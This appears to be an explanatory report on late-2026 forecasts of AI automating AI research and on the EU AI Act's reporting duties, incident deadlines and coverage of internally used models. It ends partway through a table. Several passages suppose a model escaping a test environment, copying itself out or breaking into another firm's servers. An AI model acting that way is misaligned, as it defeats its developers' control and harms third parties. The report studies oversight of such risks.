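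Cotra explains why researchers must work far more than 1.7 times as fast to speed up AI progress 1.7-fold. AI improves when companies use more computation for training and when researchers find methods that get more out of the same computation. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress. For total progress to double while training computation keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution from better methods has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total rate, so methods have to improve three times as fast.

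Finding better methods also takes computation, because researchers have to run experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and experimental computation matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. Tripling the pace without extra computation would then take nine times as much work, and doubling it four times as much. Good ideas also run out sooner when research is faster, so Cotra arrives at a rough figure of 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

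This would change the August model's answer considerably. If coding uplift were already 10 in November 2026, the excess would have to grow only from 9 to 19, which would take until about April 2027 with a five-month doubling time. But Cotra's figure covers all research work, and each assumption behind it could be wrong by a lot.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

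| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use researcher Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | during 2027 |
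| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill at choosing which experiments to run. The group runs many simulations of the full model with different assumptions. For this forecast, it kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. When it also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date became later, because the remaining simulations grew more slowly.

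Most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An error in either source would move several of the dates at once. For example, METR got a figure of 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.3 would have given little reason to rewrite the forecasts.

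The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion. Better data may be hard to get because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of its tests, which makes further progress difficult to see. On 20 November, METR researchers published a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

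### Reasons to expect a later date

On a November 2026 podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo thought the chance was more than 50%.

Their main disagreement is about whether software alone can keep an intelligence explosion going. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data. Better AI finds more efficient ways to use them, which produces still better AI, and so on. Erdil doesn't deny that this could happen, but thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that the cycle would produce something like ten years of progress in six months before running out of improvements.

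METR's study is good evidence that AI is speeding up research now, while Anthropic's computing power is still growing. It doesn't settle how much AI could speed up research without more computing power. The redacted material on bottlenecks might have helped to answer that.

Kokotajlo replied that AI seems close to automating the whole research process, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects the faster research that follows to remove current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn. That would answer Erdil's doubts, but Kokotajlo's argument assumes that the cycle of AI improving AI is strong enough to overcome the obstacles that might stop it.

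Even Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance before 2029 is hardly reassuring. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needed a plan in either case.

AI cannot yet automate AI research but will claim that it can, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The article describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain.

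An AI that gets 15% of the way to a good human idea is clearly not a Superhuman AI Researcher. The result agrees with METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions by itself. But the test covers only one invention, and models that cannot invent a technique alone may still save researchers much time by writing code and running experiments. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The test is therefore better evidence of how far AI was from replacing researchers in October than of how long it will take to get there.

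Another Epoch AI test suggests that the remaining gap could shrink quickly. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the best models scored 65% on a wider set of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks and scoring differed, so the two results don't give a rate of improvement.

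Others expect dates between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, thought AI might surpass top experts at all intellectual work done on a computer in three to four years. In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said progress could stall because further gains might require an entirely new approach to AI, which AI built with the current approach might be unable to invent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

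Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, has a forecast closer to Kokotajlo's. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

These are the views of a few people who think about AI professionally, and they don't show what most experts believe. Past forecasts give some idea of how seriously to take them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

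The forecasters who expected too much were usually company leaders, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when a leader predicted something within six months, it typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress, which had been 65 to 90% as fast as it predicted.

This record is a good reason not to dismiss the short forecasts, but a weaker reason to accept a particular date, because 18 months of rapid progress makes anyone who predicted rapid progress look accurate. Forecasters who were right about test scores could also be wrong about automated research, which has not happened yet.

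### What if companies slow down?

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Its August forecasts were explicitly for a world that goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so they cannot be read as unconditional predictions of when these systems will exist.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a slowdown that would delay it beyond that year has a 25% chance of happening. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 75% of 60%, or 45%. If the slowdown happened and the system didn't arrive in 2027, the 60% forecast could still have been sound.

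According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September 2026 to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. METR's study then gave outsiders some evidence for his concern, though Anthropic kept most of the best evidence private.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantially slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies don't know how to make a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably share human goals, and that letting an unreliable one improve itself would be extremely dangerous. They also expect that China could steal the method for training one. Christiano wants to pause progress in the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and safety research catch up.

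Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which fits his forecast of only a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. A company or country that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that if a global treaty might be necessary, the United States should stop antagonising China now.

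## What must companies report, and how soon?

The AI Office learns about an advanced model mainly from the company that develops it. The company must tell the Office that the model is large enough to count as carrying systemic risk, and must report serious incidents. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also sends a safety framework and a report on each model. Some incidents must be reported within two days. But AI speeding up the company's own research does not by itself trigger a report, although this is the change that matters most in forecasts that expect AGI soon.

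The Act sets only one numerical reporting deadline for providers of general-purpose models, two weeks for the first notification. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the others, which only signatories have promised to meet.

| Report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk | Two weeks after the company meets the threshold or knows that it will | Law |
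| Safety framework | Final version within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; the Office receives it within five business days | Code |
| Model report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Code |
| Updated model report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, and sooner after some changes | Code |
| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Law |
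| The same report, for signatories | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Code |
| Follow-up reports on an incident | Every four weeks until the company resolves it, then a final report within 60 days | Code |

### The notification

The two-week notification period in the European Commission's *Article 52* can start before training does. A company has to reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep tracking its computation in case the model crosses the threshold later. If a company fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company.

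This is the earliest report, but it contains very little. The company gives its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it made the estimate. It doesn't have to describe what the model will be able to do. Only a company that disputes the classification has to send much more, and the Commission expects this to include test results or forecasts of them.

Further training by the same company doesn't create a new model, so it doesn't require a second notification, even if the model becomes far more capable.

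### The safety framework and the model report

The safety framework describes a company's general approach to managing the risks of its models. For each of the main risks, the company defines tiers of dangerous ability and the protections it would need at each tier. It must also estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

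The AI Office therefore receives the companies' own unredacted forecasts. These could be better informed than most public forecasts, since companies know about their unreleased models. They concern dangerous abilities rather than an Automated Coder, but the two overlap. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and their description of loss of control includes models that create or improve other AI by themselves.

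After releasing a model, a company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a new way of developing models could make their risks unacceptable.

In the model report, which covers a particular model, the company justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and gives the results of its safety tests, with at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. It also includes any available reports by outside evaluators. The company must also describe two things that bear directly on automated research: how it has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

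The report is due by the day of release, so the Office may have no time to read it before the public starts using the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days (about three weeks) later. The company must still promptly send a shorter version that gives its justification for the release and describes any major changes to the risks.

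A company must update the report when it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. For instance, the model might have gained new abilities or tools, or a similar model might have caused a serious incident. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The six-month limit for the most capable models also applies, but the company can skip that update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or if a more capable model is less than a month from release.

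### Serious incidents

The deadline for the first report of an incident depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Deadline for signatories |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

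These deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere. The Code doesn't explain why a company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack. One plausible reason is that an attack may still be spreading, while it can take time to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

The time limit starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If a model attacks a hospital in January and the company first connects the attack to its model in April, a report in April is on time.

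The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The analysis of the cause can follow later. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the underlying risk. This has no deadline, so the final report could arrive many months after the incident.

### Companies that have not signed

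Meta and other companies outside the Code still have to notify the Commission within two weeks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the rule for their other obligations in *Article 55*. A company that doesn't follow an approved code or a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

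A company that has not signed the Code could still adopt its deadlines, or it could propose its own. It might argue that three weeks is soon enough to report a cyberattack. The Commission could disagree, but it would have to show that the delay was undue. A signatory that took three weeks would have missed a deadline it had accepted, but its legal liability would still depend on whether it broke the Act, because the Code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

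A company outside the Code sends the AI Office a model report only if it chooses to. According to the European Commission, it must still keep technical documentation and hand it over when the Office asks. The Office therefore has to ask these companies for information more often, and Christoph notes that they can expect to provide more detail as well. Unlike Meta, xAI has committed to these deadlines, because they are in the one chapter of the Code it signed.

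### One model, from planning to incident

Suppose a company that has signed the Code decides on 1 December 2026 to train a model well above the threshold. By 1 March 2027 its staff are using an early version, and the company's research is moving twice as fast as before. It releases the model on 1 September. On 4 October the model breaks into another firm's servers, and on 11 October the company realises its model was responsible. The company resolves the incident on 1 December.

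The table shows the latest date on which the AI Office would learn each fact if the company meets every deadline.

| Fact | When it happens | When the Office learns of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans a very large model | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Notification |
| How the company intends to manage the risks | By 12 January 2027 | 19 January 2027 | Safety framework |
| The model has sped up research | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027, or 22 September with the extension | Model report |
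| The model is on the market | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 | Model report |
| The model has broken into another firm's servers | 4 October 2027 | 16 October 2027 | First incident report |
| Why the model did it | 4 October 2027 | 30 January 2028 | Final incident report |

The Office learns of the break-in five days after the company understands it, but may not learn of the faster research until six months after it starts. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027, those six months could be the most important of the decade.

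The Office could learn about it earlier in two ways. First, if the company decides that faster research makes its safety framework inadequate, it must revise the framework and explain why, perhaps in April, but that decision depends entirely on the company's judgement. Second, if its previous best model is still due for six-monthly updates, one will fall between March and September and should describe in general terms how the company uses AI to develop its models. The company might write only that AI tools assist with research, which was already true of every leading company in 2026.

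The company might never report some facts to the Office. It must say that it used the model for research, but not how much faster the research became, unless it measured this as part of a safety test. It may not know, since METR's study of Anthropic left the size of the speedup very uncertain. The company also has no separate duty to report a near miss, which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. If the model tried to escape from a test environment in May and a security filter stopped it, the attempt might appear in the September report or not at all.

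The largest gap would occur if the company never released the model, because the Office would receive no model report and might know only that someone had planned a very large training run. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of pre-training (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but lawyers disagree about what the Commission can do before a release. If the company's internal use in March legally counted as placing the model on the market, the report would be due in March instead of September.

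If a company had not signed the Code, the Office could count on receiving only the December notification and an October incident report, which would have no deadline set in days.

### Are days and weeks fast enough?

One defence of the EU's system is that slow fines don't matter much if the reports come quickly. A fine in 2030 can't stop a cyberattack in 2027, but a report within five days might help the Office warn other companies or ask for the model's withdrawal. The deadlines for reporting incidents seem short enough, because even if the benefit of AI coding tools doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, very little changes in five days.

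But companies' reporting depends partly on the fines. The prospect of a fine is one reason to file an awkward report on time, and a company that expects to have superhuman AI in 2027 may not worry much about a penalty several years later. This is less of a problem with hacking, because the victim may notice it. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, and OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. Faster research inside a company has no such victim, so reports about it depend more on the company's honesty, and they also have the longest deadlines.

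The other weakness is the definition of a "serious" incident. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's does not, and the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that a hack that caused little damage was not a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open and gives companies some leeway. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

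Companies may already be using that leeway. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, which outside researchers made public, and may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. A two-day or five-day deadline doesn't ensure prompt reporting if the company decides that the deadline doesn't apply.

Companies have reasons to report in doubtful cases. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, sees this as a way to make coming forward less damaging. Staying silent is also risky if someone else might reveal the incident. Still, a company has an obvious conflict of interest when it decides whether its own model caused "serious" harm.

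The six-month interval for updates is outdated. Samwald and colleagues published the Code in July 2025, during the period that METR later used as its baseline for Anthropic's progress. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, six months bring as much progress as a year did when the drafters chose the interval. To keep the amount of progress between reports the same, companies would have to provide updates every three months and review their safety frameworks every six months instead of annually.

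The six-month interval matters less for released models because it is only a maximum. A company must finish an update before it releases a deliberate change, and a company that launches a new model every few months must also write a new report each time. The interval matters mostly when the model stays the same but the company starts using it differently, for instance to run experiments that its researchers used to run. The company is supposed to update its report then too, but only if it thinks the change undermines its earlier justification.

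The Code's chairs and vice-chairs expected it to need revision. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. A review two years after publication would fall in July 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher might be months away by then or already exist. The chairs and vice-chairs also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the latest developments and working out what they meant for its work. They wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, but a year later 38 people worked on AI safety at the Office, which may be too few to read companies' reports promptly.

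The Office can ask about automated research without waiting for a new Code. It learns from the notification which companies are training very large models, and since August 2026 it can demand further information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Office had sent requests to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It could ask the leading companies every month how much of their research AI does and how much faster their models are improving. In the example, a request in early April could reveal the faster research about five months before the model report, provided the company accepted that the Office may ask about an unreleased model.

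## Do the rules apply to a model before it is released?

The AI Act clearly applies to a model once a company offers it in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies earlier, and no court has decided the question. The Commission maintains that a company's duties begin when it starts training the model. Some lawyers think the Act's exclusion for research and testing covers everything before release. Arguably, the duties could also begin when the company's own staff start using the model in their work. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the model involved will probably be available only to staff. The AI Office might then learn of the model at the time, months later or never, depending on which reading of the Act is correct.

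### The gap between internal use and release

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its new models for its own research before the public gets anything comparable.

| Model | OpenBrain starts using it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nothing, because OpenBrain decides not to release it yet |
| Agent-3, a superhuman coder | March 2027 | A weaker and cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 |
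| Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | September 2027 | Nothing, but a leaked memo reveals the model in October 2027 |

When customers can first use Agent-3-mini, Agent-3 has been writing OpenBrain's code for four months, and Agent-4 is two months away. If the duties began only at release, OpenBrain would send the AI Office its first 2027 report on a new model in July, and that report would cover Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3.

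Real companies also use models before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives several examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and Anthropic's staff used successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. In early 2026, METR estimated that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that one of the models involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was for internal use only, and that OpenAI found it had the "broadest confirmed role".

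Two months is shorter than the gap in the scenario, but the gap could grow. Today a company that holds back a good model loses sales to its competitors. But a model that could replace a research team might be worth more inside the company than on sale, especially if selling it helped competitors catch up. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

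### What the Act covers and excludes

Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the rules for AI systems apply when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market. Read literally, it would let a company use a model internally for years without coming under the model rules.

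Several passages also exclude research or internal use.

| Passage | What it excludes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service | Does not cover testing in the real world |
| Article 2(6) | Models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research | Science must be the "sole purpose" |
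| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Ends when the model reaches the market |
| Recital 97 | A company's own model, if it uses the model only for internal processes | The processes must not be essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights |

Some of the passages that help the AI Office most are in the EU AI Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble. This is a problem for the Office because courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Under Recital 114, providers should manage systemic risks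 throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run under the European Commission's guidelines.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, while the AI Act has no such explicit requirement.

### Do the duties begin with training?

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, argues for starting early because he thinks the risk arises once the technology exists, whether or not it has been publicly launched. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a model can break out of a test.

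The Act's notification rule also supports the Commission's view. A company may have to report a model before it finishes training, which would be strange if the rules applied only after release. According to Lexis+, a Commission question-and-answer document says that this and some other duties relate to the development stage.

But if every duty began with pre-training, Article 2(8) would exclude little more than small early experiments, because the long training run and the tests that follow are the main part of developing a model. The Act also defines a provider as a company that places a model on the EU market. It makes sense to require a company that plans to sell a model to prepare for the sale, but a company with no such plan may not be the model's provider.

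Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the AI Act "product legislation" and finds that experts haven't agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. Product law usually doesn't cover prototypes. For example, a toymaker can build a dangerous toy in its workshop, and the safety rules apply when it starts selling the toy. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the research exclusion exempts testing from the Act.

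The comparison with a toy prototype fails if a model can escape its developer's control by itself. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental AI that starts operating in the real world. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a test its developers thought they had contained. The company would say it never chose to test anything in the real world. Gori points to a similar problem under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Regulators would have to decide whether good intentions are enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

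The disagreement is smaller for a model that is eventually released. Suppose a company starts training a model in January, releases it in September and doesn't check whether it can help hackers until the last week of August. After the release, the Commission could argue that the company failed to assess the risks properly, and could use evidence from the spring to support this. Pistillo treats the duty to assess a model before its release as a separate question from whether the Act covers models that only staff use. If the company never released the model, the Commission would first have to show that the Act applied.

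The Commission itself seems unsure. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. If the duties always began with pre-training, the Commission would hardly need to ask whether internal use counts. Lagodinsky thinks a case-by-case approach gives companies too little legal certainty and wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible.

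The Commission could do that fairly quickly. It opened the consultation on its guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published the final version less than three months later. At the same speed, a revision started in December 2026 would be ready by March 2027, the month OpenBrain starts using Agent-3 in the scenario. Companies could still challenge the new guidelines' interpretation in court.

### Does use by staff count as placing on the market?

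Pistillo offers a way to cover internal models without starting the duties at pre-training. The models that leading companies use internally are usually general-purpose. To do useful work, they need tools, such as access to the company's code and computers, and a model with these tools is part of an AI system. When the company gives that system to staff in the EU, it puts it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model inside then counts as being on the market.

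This would also avoid an odd result in which the Act could cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on a far more capable general-purpose model.

The argument is weak where it relies on Recital 97. Article 2 mentions putting into service for systems but not for models. The Commission could argue that the recital explains what placing a model on the market means. A company could reply that the recital adds a rule that lawmakers left out of the article.

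Pistillo also considers a broader argument that any use of a model in the company's own business places it on the market. An EU law on products linked to deforestation defines commercial activity in a similar way. But Pistillo finds this reading less persuasive because it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

A company could still rely on Recital 97's exception for internal processes, which would probably cover a model that only summarises staff meetings. A model that helps to build the company's next product is harder to exempt, because its work may be essential to something the company sells. The company might answer that this help isn't essential, since it built and sold models long before AI could help much. The Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, presumably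 when those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

The exception may not apply to models with systemic risk, because it is directly followed by a sentence that such models should "always" be subject to the duties. "Always" probably doesn't include the time before they reach the market, though, because the recital's next sentence again excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping.

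If AI research counts as "scientific research" under Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, a company could develop a model solely to automate AI research and keep it outside the Act. Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the model or system reaches the market or goes into service. The Act doesn't define either term, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year are scientific research, while developing a product or scaling up its production is product research.

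By analogy, a company that trains a small model to deceive people so that it can study deception is doing science. A company that uses AI to get more work out of its chips is doing product research, so it could not use the scientific exemption even if its staff published some of their findings.

Companies could instead point to the GDPR's broad definition of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. Size isn't a reliable test either, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. A company's purpose can also be hard to establish, because a method its researchers discover out of curiosity may end up in its next product. Still, a company that used the same model for experiments, product code and office work would struggle to show that science was its only purpose.

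Even under Pistillo's interpretation, the Act probably doesn't cover research and testing done before staff start using a model. The Commission could therefore have a good argument for supervising a model that runs a company's research, but a weaker one for punishing a company whose model escaped during a test.

### Can the Code of Practice fill the gap?

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether companies have kept their commitments under the Code of Practice. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and to continue developing or using a model only if those risks are acceptable. These commitments cover work before release. Pandit also wants regulators to specify which safety measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes a problem.

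OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to these commitments, so the AI Office can ask about them without first settling what "placing on the market" means. But the Code is voluntary, and a fine requires a breach of the Act. If Article 2 excludes the research, a company that breaks its commitments might lose the Commission's trust without owing a fine.

A stronger theory is that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exclusion. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic suggested this to Bloomberg. The theory would be easiest to defend if the company later sold the model or already sold another version from the same pre-training run, and much harder to defend for a research model that the company never intended to sell.

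### What could the AI Office demand?

The table compares the three possible starting points for the duties. It assumes that the model carries systemic risk and that no research exemption applies once staff use it. How a successor is treated depends on whether it comes from the same pre-training run as the model already on sale.

| Model | If duties start at release | If duties start with use by staff in the EU | If duties start with training |
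|---|---|---|---|
| Never offered in the EU | No duties | No duties, unless staff in the EU use it | Duties in theory, but hard to defend in court |
| Used only by staff | No duties | All duties once staff in the EU use it | Risk assessment, security and incident reporting from the start of training |
| Unreleased successor from the same run | All duties already apply | All duties already apply | All duties already apply |
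| Unreleased successor from a new run | No duties until release | All duties once staff in the EU use it | Risk assessment, security and incident reporting from the start of training |

### A model never offered in the EU

Suppose an American company trains a very large model in Texas and offers it only to American customers. The model could still harm Europeans, for instance by attacking a German website. The Act's definition of systemic risk takes account of effects in the EU, but whether the Act applies depends mainly on whether a model is placed on the EU market. The Commission would struggle to show that it could regulate the training of a model nobody in the EU could use.

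A possible exception is Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that automates research abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe. But this provision covers systems rather than models, and the Act places no requirements on most AI systems. It wouldn't clearly entitle the AI Office to the safety documents that makers of models with systemic risk have to prepare.

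If the company sells other models in the EU, the Office can demand information it needs to check those models. For example, it could ask whether the American model helped to train them. If the company sells nothing in the EU, the Office would probably have to rely on voluntary cooperation. Such cooperation can be slow even with a company that does business in Europe. Anthropic, for example, did not agree to share Mythos until June 2026, according to The Next Web.

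### A model used only by staff

Now suppose the company doesn't sell the model, but 500 of its employees, 20 of whom work in Dublin, use it every day to design and run experiments.

If use by staff counts, the Act applies to the model because the Dublin employees use it. The AI Office could then demand the technical documentation and the risk assessment, require reports of serious incidents and ask to test the model. If the company has signed the Code, its model report would also be due when those employees start using the model.

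Under the Commission's interpretation, the company's duties would start earlier, with risk assessment required from the first day of pre-training. But the Office might receive the model report later, because the Code ties that report to release. If internal use didn't count as release, the Office would have to request the information itself. To do that in time, it would need to know the model existed, perhaps from the notification, and suspect that something important was happening.

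The company could also take away the Dublin employees' access to the model. The model would still do the same research and pose the same risks, but the company could argue that nobody was using it in the EU. Losing access would inconvenience a company with a large European office but barely affect one with 20 employees there.

If the rules apply only after release, the Office has no direct claim to documents about an unreleased model. It could still ask how the company's released models contribute to its research, since signatories must describe this in their model reports. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own". To avoid a fine, a company that refused would have to persuade a court that the request went beyond the Act.

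Some of the Office's powers would be of little use against an unreleased model, even if the Act applied to it. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this would have little effect if only the company's staff had access. It would be more useful to order the company to reduce the risks, perhaps by limiting the model's access to the internet or to the company's own code. Pandit warns that a company could respond by shutting down one model and continuing with another.

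### An unreleased successor to a model already on sale

Suppose a company releases a model in January 2026, then spends a year improving it with reinforcement learning. By January 2027, its staff are using a far more capable version that customers can't get.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the new version still counts as the January 2026 model, because both come from the same pre-training run. That model is already on the market, so the company must keep its documentation up to date and continue assessing its risks, including those from the new version. The AI Office could ask what the new version can do, how staff use it and how it differs from the public one, and could also ask to test it.

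This is the AI Office's strongest case. The broad definition of a model gives companies extra time for versions of earlier models, but it stops them from avoiding the rules for newer models by keeping the best version for themselves.

If the company instead starts a new pre-training run, the successor is a new model, and it is again uncertain whether the rules cover internal use. The Office could still ask whether the public model wrote the successor's training code or generated its training data, because signatories must report how they use the public model to develop other models, and Recital 110 mentions models that train other models as a source of systemic risk. The Office would learn something about how the company built the successor, but perhaps not what the successor can do.

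If OpenBrain made Agent-3-mini by compressing Agent-3, the two might legally be the same model. Releasing the weaker Agent-3-mini in July would then also place Agent-3 on the market, and the AI Office could demand information about Agent-3 even though OpenBrain kept it for itself. If OpenBrain trained it separately, the Office might learn very little about Agent-3 from the release of Agent-3-mini.

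## How does the Commission get from a first question to an order or a fine?

The Commission does not have to open formal proceedings to order a company to change or withdraw a model. To fine the company, it must open proceedings, send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency it can keep a model off the market before it opens a case, but only if the company appears to have broken the AI Act. The minimum periods in the law add up to a few weeks, but gathering evidence, testing the model and arguing about the results would take much longer.

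The table lists the steps in their usual order. Most details come from Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the rules of procedure that the European Commission adopted in July 2026.

| Step | Provision | Minimum time for the company |
|---|---|---|
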